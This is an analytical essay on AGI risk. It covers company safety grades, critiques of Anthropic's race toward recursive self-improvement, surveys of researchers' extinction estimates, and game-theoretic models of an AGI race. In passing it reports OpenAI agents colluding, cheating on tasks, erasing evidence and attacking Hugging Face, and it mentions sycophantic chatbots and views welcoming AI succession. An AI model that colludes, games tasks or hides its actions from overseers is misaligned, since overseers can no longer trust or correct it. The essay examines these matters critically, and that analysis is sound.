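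Anthropic deserves credit for letting critics see unflattering material. But limited capability is a poor thing to rely on for safety, since the company is working to make its models more capable. If METR is right, the risk will rise with each better model unless the safeguards improve at least as fast. METR also had no power to stop anything and could only publish its opinion.

### The AI Safety Index

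The most systematic comparison of the companies is the AI Safety Index, whose latest edition appeared in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the experts' grades in each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

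| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |
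| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | D- |

The institute also prints OpenAI's overall grade as C+ in one place, but C fits the way it graded the other scores.

The average hides the low grades for "existential safety", the area that matters most for AGI. This area covers a company's preparation for systems that match or exceed people, and no company did better than a D+, which is worth 1.3. Anthropic's overall score is twice that, partly because it publishes more about its models than its rivals do. Openness is useful, but a company can be open without having a plan for such systems.

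The reviewers also doubted some of the technical plans. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention". Researchers might see in a model's internal workings that it is deceiving them and still not know how to make it honest. A reviewer also argued that alignment can work "too well", as when a chatbot trained to please people agrees with a user who is thinking of suicide.

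The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. When it published the grades, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Only one of the 37 indicators directly concerns the companies' goal, and it records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. If the institute's views affected the results, they probably lowered every company's grade, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades themselves. Small gaps, such as the hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, are meaningless.

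The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies report and cannot always distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. Researchers who surveyed AGI projects had the same difficulty with projects that said nothing. The evidence also ends before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, so OpenAI may do better in the next edition, unless the reviewers give more weight to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Is Anthropic racing to recursive self-improvement?

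On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026).

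There is good evidence that Anthropic is using AI to build AI quickly. In June, according to Fortune, the company said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share offering put Claude's share of the code above 90% and told investors that the company "may imminently meet" its own scaling policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. It also cites a METR report as evidence that AI has made development at Anthropic nearly twice as fast. The gap between eight times the code and twice the speed is a reason for caution, because writing code is only part of AI research, and Claude can write nearly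 all of it while people still decide what to try.

The evidence that Anthropic wants to get there first is mostly in how it addresses investors. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that, according to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage. An advantage over competitors is worth most to a company that is ahead of them. This pitch is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "if at all".

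Other parts of the statement are weaker. Anthropic weakened its scaling policy less quietly than the statement suggests, since CNN covered the change in February and Khlaaf took it for an announcement aimed at customers. The claim that Anthropic is not safe also applies to every other company in the AI Safety Index, where Anthropic came first. Tegmark, who chairs the institute behind the Index, signed the statement and called Anthropic "the most guilty" of the companies. David Krueger, one of the Index's reviewers, signed as well. Signing is consistent with ranking Anthropic first, because a company may have the best safeguards and also do the most to speed up the race. Someone who thinks no lab's safeguards are adequate will care more about the speed.

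The signatories also want different things. They include campaigners for a pause and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, a distributor of open models, also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, which received an F in the Index. Their agreement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's political influence. It is weaker evidence of their views on recursive self-improvement, which some of them would presumably welcome from somebody else.

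In Nolan's article, which appeared ten days later, Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company had tried to show that it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that "we remain true to our vision", but did not address the charges one by one. On the first day of trading, Amodei said that Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). In September, when a researcher resigned in protest, the company had defended itself by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

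The Index supports the claim about safeguards, but that claim doesn't answer the critics' charge. They say Anthropic is building something it believes it may be unable to control, which can be true even if it is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic could answer by naming a result that would make it stop automating its own research, whatever its competitors did. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he says he is unsure whether thinking you can do it more safely makes it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone. But he argues that a company that does so must do everything in its power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

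### Who should make the decisions?

A week after the statement, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, spoke in favor of keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

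Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The report does not show that Anthropic plans to put machines in charge, because the beliefs of some employees are not company policy, and Altman and Wang compete with Anthropic. Amodei's distinction is sound in some cases, such as that of a passenger in a driverless car, who has handed over a life-critical decision but still has a vote. But many decisions fall between driving and governing. If a health service lets an AI decide which patients get a scarce treatment, the AI is both completing a task for the health service and governing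 the patients.

Amodei and Altman both say they want democratic control, and legislatures already give them a chance to accept some. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote on X that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic refused to back a California AI safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. Companies are entitled to lobby, and some of their objections may have improved the bills, but a state-required audit is one of the few checks that a lab could not later rewrite by itself.

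## What do AI researchers think about the risks of AGI?

Company policies are weak evidence of what individual researchers believe, and surveys are better. The two best-known surveys asked different questions, so the same people could have given both sets of answers, even though the results appear to contradict each other. In a University College London (UCL) survey, 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

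### Putting a number on extinction

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed a survey to researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of those with working addresses, 2,778 people, or 15%, answered at least one question. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the results of a 2024 round were still to come.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report how likely researchers thought it was that AI would wipe out humanity or cause an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. Different groups answered different versions of the question. The median answer was 5% among those asked about future AI advances, 5% among those asked the same question about only the next 100 years, and 10% among those asked whether people's inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome.

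The higher estimate for extinction through loss of control is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and probably held similar views. The mention of control may have brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome seem more likely. AI Impacts found a comparable effect in researchers' forecasts of when machines will reach various abilities. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that people give later dates when they estimate the chance of an event within a fixed number of years than when they estimate how many years it will take to reach a fixed chance.

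The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. It is safer to conclude that a large minority of researchers, perhaps half, think the chance of catastrophe is far from negligible.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes two researchers who objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who already fear extinction. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part, but complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

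Van Erven has a point, since people may have imagined different causes, such as an engineered plague or a machine that seizes power. But people can sensibly estimate the chance of an event without knowing its cause. Economists do this with recessions, although they can learn from past ones, whereas human extinction has no precedent.

AI Impacts concentrates on existential risk, so critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer its survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Such checks can compare groups like men and women, or senior and junior researchers, but they are less useful for comparing worried researchers with calm ones, because nobody knows how worried those who didn't reply were.

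### Naming the main worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, let researchers choose their own subject. In June and July 2024 the UCL team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a public archive to complete a survey in English. The team analysed responses from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited, and 77% of these respondents were at universities or research organisations. The team's reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey.

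The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote something. Members of the team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories for each answer. These are some of the results:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
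| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of public involvement | 0.1% |

The last row represents about four people. Hardly anyone's main worry was that the public had no say, although AI companies often promise to give it one.

Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, called the results a "clear corrective" to media hype about extinction. But in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam also conceded that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Together the two categories could cover as much as 7.4% of answers, slightly more than jobs. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a plague might well have been counted under "malicious use". Karanam noticed that few of those who worried about misuse said what use they had in mind.

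One could also regroup the other categories, and misuse and malicious use combined would come out well ahead. No grouping makes extinction the main worry of most AI researchers, but the small figure for existential risk depends partly on how Karanam and her colleagues divided the categories.

### One researcher, two answers

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, but is almost certain that fake videos will mislead voters this year. When AI Impacts asks her for a probability, she can honestly answer 10%, which puts her among the 38% to 51% who gave at least that figure. When the UCL team asks what worries her most, she can also honestly answer "misinformation", which puts her among the 97% who did not name existential risk.

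Suppose that 45 of every 100 researchers give extinction a 10% chance but worry more about something else, another 3 give it the same chance and worry about it most, and the remaining 52 think it very unlikely. AI Impacts would then find that 48% give extinction at least a 10% chance, and the UCL team would find that 3% name it as their main worry.

The UCL question cannot show how likely researchers think extinction is, because people's worry also depends on how bad a harm would be, how soon it might happen, and whether they can do something about it. This could explain why Elena worries more about fake videos than extinction, even though a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths and fake videos are unlikely to do as much harm.

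O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless infer from the answers that researchers tend to regard AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Their own survey gives a reason to doubt this, because 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% did neither, and few people would call a machine that can do most intellectual work normal. However, the team did not define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had something modest in mind.

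The question was also about "AI", which probably made people think of products they already used. Researchers might name different worries now, since the survey closed about two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which worked through problems at length before answering.

### How fast, and towards what?

In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or that the two were balanced, and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% in a British survey of the public. But O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, and only half as many saw mainly benefits.

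Optimism also did not make researchers want to hurry. About four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want fast development. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of the others). The researchers who wanted speed were not necessarily the ones with this worry, since 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named a different one. Someone who is sure that AGI will arrive anyway has less reason to ask whether anyone should build it.

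The AAAI came closer to asking about the goal in a survey of 475 of its members, which O'Donovan and colleagues also describe. Of those surveyed, 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. This is useful evidence that most AI researchers do not share the frontier labs' aim, but the choice is a little unfair to the labs, which say they are doing both. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, so some of the 77% may have put AGI second because they doubted it was feasible rather than because they thought it was undesirable.

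In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Without the sample size and the exact question, the survey is only a rough indication of opinion. It doesn't show a rise from the four in ten of 2024, because a researcher can oppose developing AI as quickly as possible and still be content with the present pace. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a few more months of testing with people who want the labs to shut down their largest training runs for good.

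In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that AI was about five times as likely to cause a deadly global catastrophe if it progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the survey's threshold of killing 10% of the world's population. Some expected smaller disasters to make governments act before that happened.

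These questions are better than a question only about extinction because they specify how fast AI improves and how many people die. Forecasters who expect different rates of progress can then find out whether they disagree about anything else.

### Interviews about automated AI research

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to far fewer people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, but asked them for their reasons. They interviewed 25 leading researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and the rest were elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

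Their usual reason, which 18 interviewees gave in some form, was that automating AI research would make other dangers worse. An AI that speeds up AI research brings forward every dangerous ability of later models, such as skill at designing weapons. Seventeen interviewees feared that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Six worried that the first company or country to automate AI research would gain a lead that nobody else could close. Field (2026) later wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at top AI companies worry most about automating "their own" job.

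Of the 20 people who gave a clear opinion, half thought that labs would keep their best automated AI researchers for internal use. A fifth expected labs to release them, mostly because labs need revenue. One former lab employee thought that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case a lab would lose money by renting that power to customers. If labs do keep their best systems internal, outsiders will judge the danger from weaker models than the ones the labs are using.

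Researchers at labs and universities disagreed about whether automation would lead to explosive growth. Most of those at labs saw a fairly clear path from coding assistants to systems that do AI research by themselves, while academics more often expected serious obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce an idea that changes a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such an idea in advance. Fifteen interviewees, including both believers and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

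All the lab researchers said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics had often given it little thought. One academic worried about being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" for raising it. On this evidence, people at the frontier labs talk about the consequences of success more than academics do.

Researchers at the labs may also be better informed, because they see unreleased models and remember earlier predictions of failure that proved wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a lab, and labs have to impress investors. Universities have the opposite bias, since academics earn respect by finding fault. Anthropic's later figures on how much of its code Claude writes support the labs' view of the early stages. They don't show whether growth will become explosive, which depends on the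 obstacles that the academics described. Only two of the 25 researchers rejected recursive self-improvement altogether, so most of the disagreement was about how soon it would happen and how fast it would go.

That 20 out of 25 interviewees agreed does not mean that 80% of AI researchers do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement". Another ten of the 25 came through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. People who had never thought about the subject had little reason to accept. Field also devised the categories alone, and used Claude to sort the interviewees' positions for the comparisons between groups. The interviewers did look for people who disagreed with them. The arguments they collected are more informative than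 the totals.

The interviewees disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI crossed them. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the actual danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to enforce. One lab researcher thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Almost everyone preferred transparency, such as a duty to report how much AI research a company has automated. Outsiders would then know what the company was doing, but someone would still need the power to stop it.

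### Believing in a risk and taking responsibility for it

A researcher can think that AGI might kill everyone and feel no responsibility for it, perhaps because she considers her own contribution too small to matter. Most of the surveys could not detect this because they do not measure whether researchers feel responsible. AI Impacts asks researchers for forecasts about a technology they are helping to build. The UCL question about worries measures concern, and questions about pace and red lines measure what people want companies and governments to do.

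Two-thirds of the researchers surveyed by the UCL team thought that the creators of an AI system "should be held responsible" for what it does once people use it. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, since technologists have often placed the blame on users. But the statement is in the third person, so a professor who publishes a training method may think that "the people who create AI systems" are the companies that use the method. Nearly a quarter of the answers about worries concerned what users might do with AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues saw some evidence that researchers consider scientists responsible for the research and society responsible for its uses.

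Holding people responsible for harm usually means blaming or suing them afterwards. That would be too late in an existential catastrophe, so researchers would have to take responsibility before they build the system.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and asked more directly about researchers' conduct. An overwhelming majority opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, though they objected less to military logistics software. Most also thought machine learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. So researchers think they should refuse some work. But most of them can turn down weapons research and keep their careers, which is harder for someone at a frontier lab who turns down work on AGI.

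Two people with similar beliefs can also act differently. In September 2026, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, a senior Anthropic researcher said there was more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). A survey that asked them only for a probability would not have shown this difference. Signing a statement also does not necessarily commit anyone to act. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not promise to slow their own work.

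A survey question about responsibility would have to mention the respondent's own job. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a project proposal from May 2026, explores whether researchers at the labs would take a personal risk by pledging to pause their work under certain conditions. A survey could ask lab researchers what probability of extinction would make them stop working on frontier models, and what they think the probability is now. It could then ask those whose estimate exceeded their limit why they still did the work.

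## Why do people who think AGI could be disastrous still build it?

Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger have both continued to work at Anthropic despite the risks they see in AI. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilization as a whole at 10% to 25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026).

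Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, imagines a future species concluding from the writings of people who kept building AGI while warning that it could end terribly that they were delusional. But a surgeon may operate despite a 10% chance of killing the patient, if the patient would probably die without the operation. Whether the builders of AGI are in a similar position depends on what would happen if they stopped, and on consent, which a surgeon has to get from the patient.

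### The benefits are too great to delay

One argument for building AGI is that people die every year whom it could have saved by curing diseases and ending poverty, so those who can build it should not hold back. OpenAI comes close to this argument. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it wrote that AI was already unlocking new knowledge and that its responsibility was to guide that power towards lasting benefit. A year later, it called building smarter AI "imperative", within limits.

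About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. Even on the generous assumption that AGI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, counting only people alive now. If a year of safety work cut the risk from 20% to 18%, it would save 160 million expected lives, more than the 60 million lost during the delay. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1.9% would save only 8 million.

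So the case for haste is good if someone thinks the risk is tiny or that extra time would not reduce it. It is much weaker if they share Amodei's estimate, which leaves a lot of risk to remove. Anyone who also cares about future generations should be willing to wait longer, because extinction would prevent those generations from living.

Scher and colleagues object that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction is inconsistent with how people manage other dangers. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. A defender could reply that giving up a reactor means losing only some electricity, while giving up AGI might mean losing lives it could have saved. That is true, but the people who would gain from AGI are different from those who would lose. A company building it gambles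 on behalf of both a dying man, who might reasonably accept the risk, and his healthy granddaughter, who would refuse it.

### Others will build it anyway

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* makes its objection in the title. People at AI companies often answer that the product will exist whatever they do. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believes superintelligence would happen even without him. On its own, this belief justifies very little, because if Musk makes no difference, his joining does humanity no good, even if it also does no harm.

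Leaders who think they would do the job better have a stronger argument. Soares describes their position as being unable to stop the train but able to "race more safely than the competition". Spelled out, it needs three premises, and people often leave out the third:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not we do.
2. We would build it more safely than whoever would win in our place.
3. Our joining would not add more risk than our carefulness removes.

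If all three are true, the careful lab should join and try to win. An example with invented numbers shows how much this conclusion depends on the third. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if the careful lab stays out. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of winning, and winning would halve the risk. In one version, joining doesn't change anyone else's speed. In the other, it makes everyone hurry, which adds 4 percentage points to the risk whoever wins.

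| What the careful lab does | Risk if another lab wins | Risk if the careful lab wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 20% | – | 20% |
| Joins, no effect on speed | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Joins and speeds up the race | 24% | 14% | 21% |

The 17% comes from a 70% chance of facing a 20% risk plus a 30% chance of facing a 10% risk. In the last row the lab is just as careful and just as likely to win, but joining makes things worse because it adds more than the break-even 3 points of risk. If the lab had a 60% chance of winning, it could add 4 points and still lower the total to 18%. A leading lab therefore has a better case for staying in than a newcomer has for joining, though it may have become the leader by speeding up the race.

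A careful lab also reduces risk less when it takes the place of another careful lab. Suppose a second, equally careful lab joins later with the same 30% chance of winning, but takes half of that chance from the first. The second lab then removes only 1.5 points of risk instead of 3. This is a problem for an industry that several companies each entered as the responsible alternative.

Nobody knows the real figures. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique of the company, concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which would lower the risk even if Anthropic lost the race. But every strong model Anthropic releases gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry.

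The first premise is partly true. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They conclude that governments should agree to a halt in every country, led by the United States and China, but admit that the political will for one does not yet exist. Amodei calls this difficulty a "trap". In an essay quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, he wrote that taking time to build AI carefully is in tension with the need for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. He may be right that no company can escape this trap by itself. But the people who predict that "somebody will build it" are among those who could build it, and each time a capable lab acts on the prediction, it becomes more likely to come true.

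### Tan's model of the race

The finance researcher David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical account of why players might race towards a disaster they can see coming. Two players, such as the United States and China, are developing AGI. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I* and takes most of a prize worth *V*, while the other gets a share *S*, which Tan assumes is close to zero. The AGI is aligned with probability *π*, which rises as the players spend longer on safety research. If it is misaligned, it ruins both players, at a cost of *D* to each. Their expected payoffs are:

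- First to deploy: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares being first with being second. The player therefore prefers to be first whenever the prize is worth more than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large the disaster, *D*, would be.

In an invented example, the chance of alignment is 80%, the prize is 10, and the loser gains nothing. Ruin subtracts 100 from each player's payoff, and deploying subtracts 1. The first player to deploy expects 8 − 20 − 1 = −13, and the second expects −20. Because −13 is better than −20, each player rushes to deploy a system that it expects to leave it worse off. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 1.25 to 26.25. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −193 and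 −200, so each player would still prefer to go first, and the region would run from 1.25 to 251.25.

Tan then adds the belief that one's own AGI would be safer than the rival's. Suppose a player thinks the rival's system has only a 70% chance of being aligned. Coming second now means a loss of 30. By deploying first, the player would lose only 21 even if the AGI were worth nothing, and so would deploy a worthless AGI just to stop the rival. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and it grows with the player's fear of disaster. Tan argues that Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all justified moving fast by their belief that they are safer than their rivals, though at most one of them can be the safest.

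Restraint looks better once the comparison includes an outcome in which nobody deploys. In the example, this outcome is worth 0 to each player, which beats −13, so a player who expects the rival to hold back should hold back too. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of winning. He replies that their model applies before a race begins, and that once the race is under way each side has to assume the other will accelerate. Tan's model explains very well why frightened players race when each is sure the other will, but it assumes that certainty without justifying it.

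Tan considers three ways to change the result. The first is a large deposit that a player loses if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. Only the player who deploys would pay, so this cost does not cancel out. No one could collect the deposit after an extinction, so deploying without a certificate has to be enough to trigger the penalty. To make a player as cautious as society would want, the penalty would have to be twice what one player would lose from ruin, because ruin harms both players. Tan admits that no company or state could deposit that much, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help.

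The second is to share the prize. If the loser received half, nobody would gain by going first. In the example, giving the loser about 49% would be enough to delay deployment until it was worth the risk for both players together.

The third is verification, because a player who can see that its rival is years behind can take its time over safety. But near the end of the race, the slower player might learn from inspections that it is about to lose and be tempted to deploy something unsafe, so Tan would combine inspections with prize-sharing. He also predicts that smaller disasters will not stop the race, since they leave the prize intact. OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not leave the race.

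### Safety research needs frontier models

New dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, and the companies that build those models have the best access to them. It seems to follow that people who care about safety should work at such companies or start one. According to CA23, Anthropic's actual strategy is an extreme version of this reasoning, in which the company plans to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, pause, use its lead for alignment research, and then continue to superintelligence.

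The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for the premise about new dangers. According to Thompson, OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages about how to collaborate, cheat on their tasks and erase the evidence. Researchers could not have learned this from a model too weak to break out. Unfortunately, they learned it through an attack on another company that had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

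Some people also hope that AI will do the safety research. Fortune (2026) reports that some expect recursive self-improvement to produce a breakthrough on alignment, while many safety experts fear that alignment would not keep pace with everything else the AI accelerated. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to share some of that fear. According to Axios, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

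The plan to pause and use up a lead also works only if the lead is long enough, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month. If alignment turned out to need a year of work, the company would have to choose between falling more than eleven months behind and going ahead with the work unfinished. It could avoid that choice only by building a longer lead, which means racing harder now.

Another difficulty is that people can study a model without building it. METR reviewed Anthropic's risks without training a competing system, and a law could give outside researchers much wider access than companies now choose to offer. Defenders can reply that no such law exists, so a researcher who wants to examine the best models this year may have to join a lab. That is a reasonable defence of taking a job at a lab, but a weaker one of founding a new frontier lab, which adds a competitor.

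### Insiders can shape the rules

Governments listen to successful companies, and a careful company will ask for better rules than a careless one, so a careful company should try to succeed commercially. CA23 considers the policy influence that comes with commercial success one of the best arguments for Anthropic's strategy.

Anthropic has used its position to push for regulation. In June 2026 Amodei proposed giving the government legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Fortune reports that Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors.

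Critics doubt Amodei's motive for proposing regulation. The New Republic noted that he published his plan as Anthropic neared a valuation of $1 trillion, and that the products he wanted to regulate were making him rich. Axios expected people to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Strict rules can have that effect, because a rich company can afford an audit that would bankrupt a small one. But a power to block deployments would apply to Anthropic too, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows that the government is willing to use such powers against it. It is better to judge each rule by its effects than by who proposed it. By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed, since it would not back the California safety bill as first written.

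A company or a person can influence the rules without winning the race. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his post received more than 100 million views in a day, and Thompson reports that dozens of politicians called for new safety rules. People listened partly because Coxon had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. His example supports the case for having worked at an AI company, but it also suggests that a person can sometimes do more by leaving.

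### AI as humanity's successor

All of these arguments treat human extinction as something to avoid, but a few people in AI deny that it would be so bad. They hold that what matters is intelligence, or consciousness, wherever it occurs, and that AIs will eventually have more of it than people do. They conclude that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AIs to replace humanity.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, has said that "we should not resist succession". In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he explained that biological extinction was not the point, because humanity's understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, recounts a quarrel in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist"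 for siding with people against digital life. Musk has since moved towards Page's side. According to Zhou's *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), by November 2026 he was writing that serving as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence would be a good fate for humanity.

Nobody has measured how common such views are. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has guessed that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they expect AIs to be morally superior, and another 5% because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive.

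Someone who shares these values still has a strong reason to be careful. A misaligned superintelligence might feel nothing and spend the galaxy's resources on a goal that no one, human or machine, would enjoy. That would defeat Sutton's hope for consciousness along with everyone else's hopes. So a believer in succession should want researchers to solve alignment and find out which machines are conscious before anyone risks building a superintelligence.

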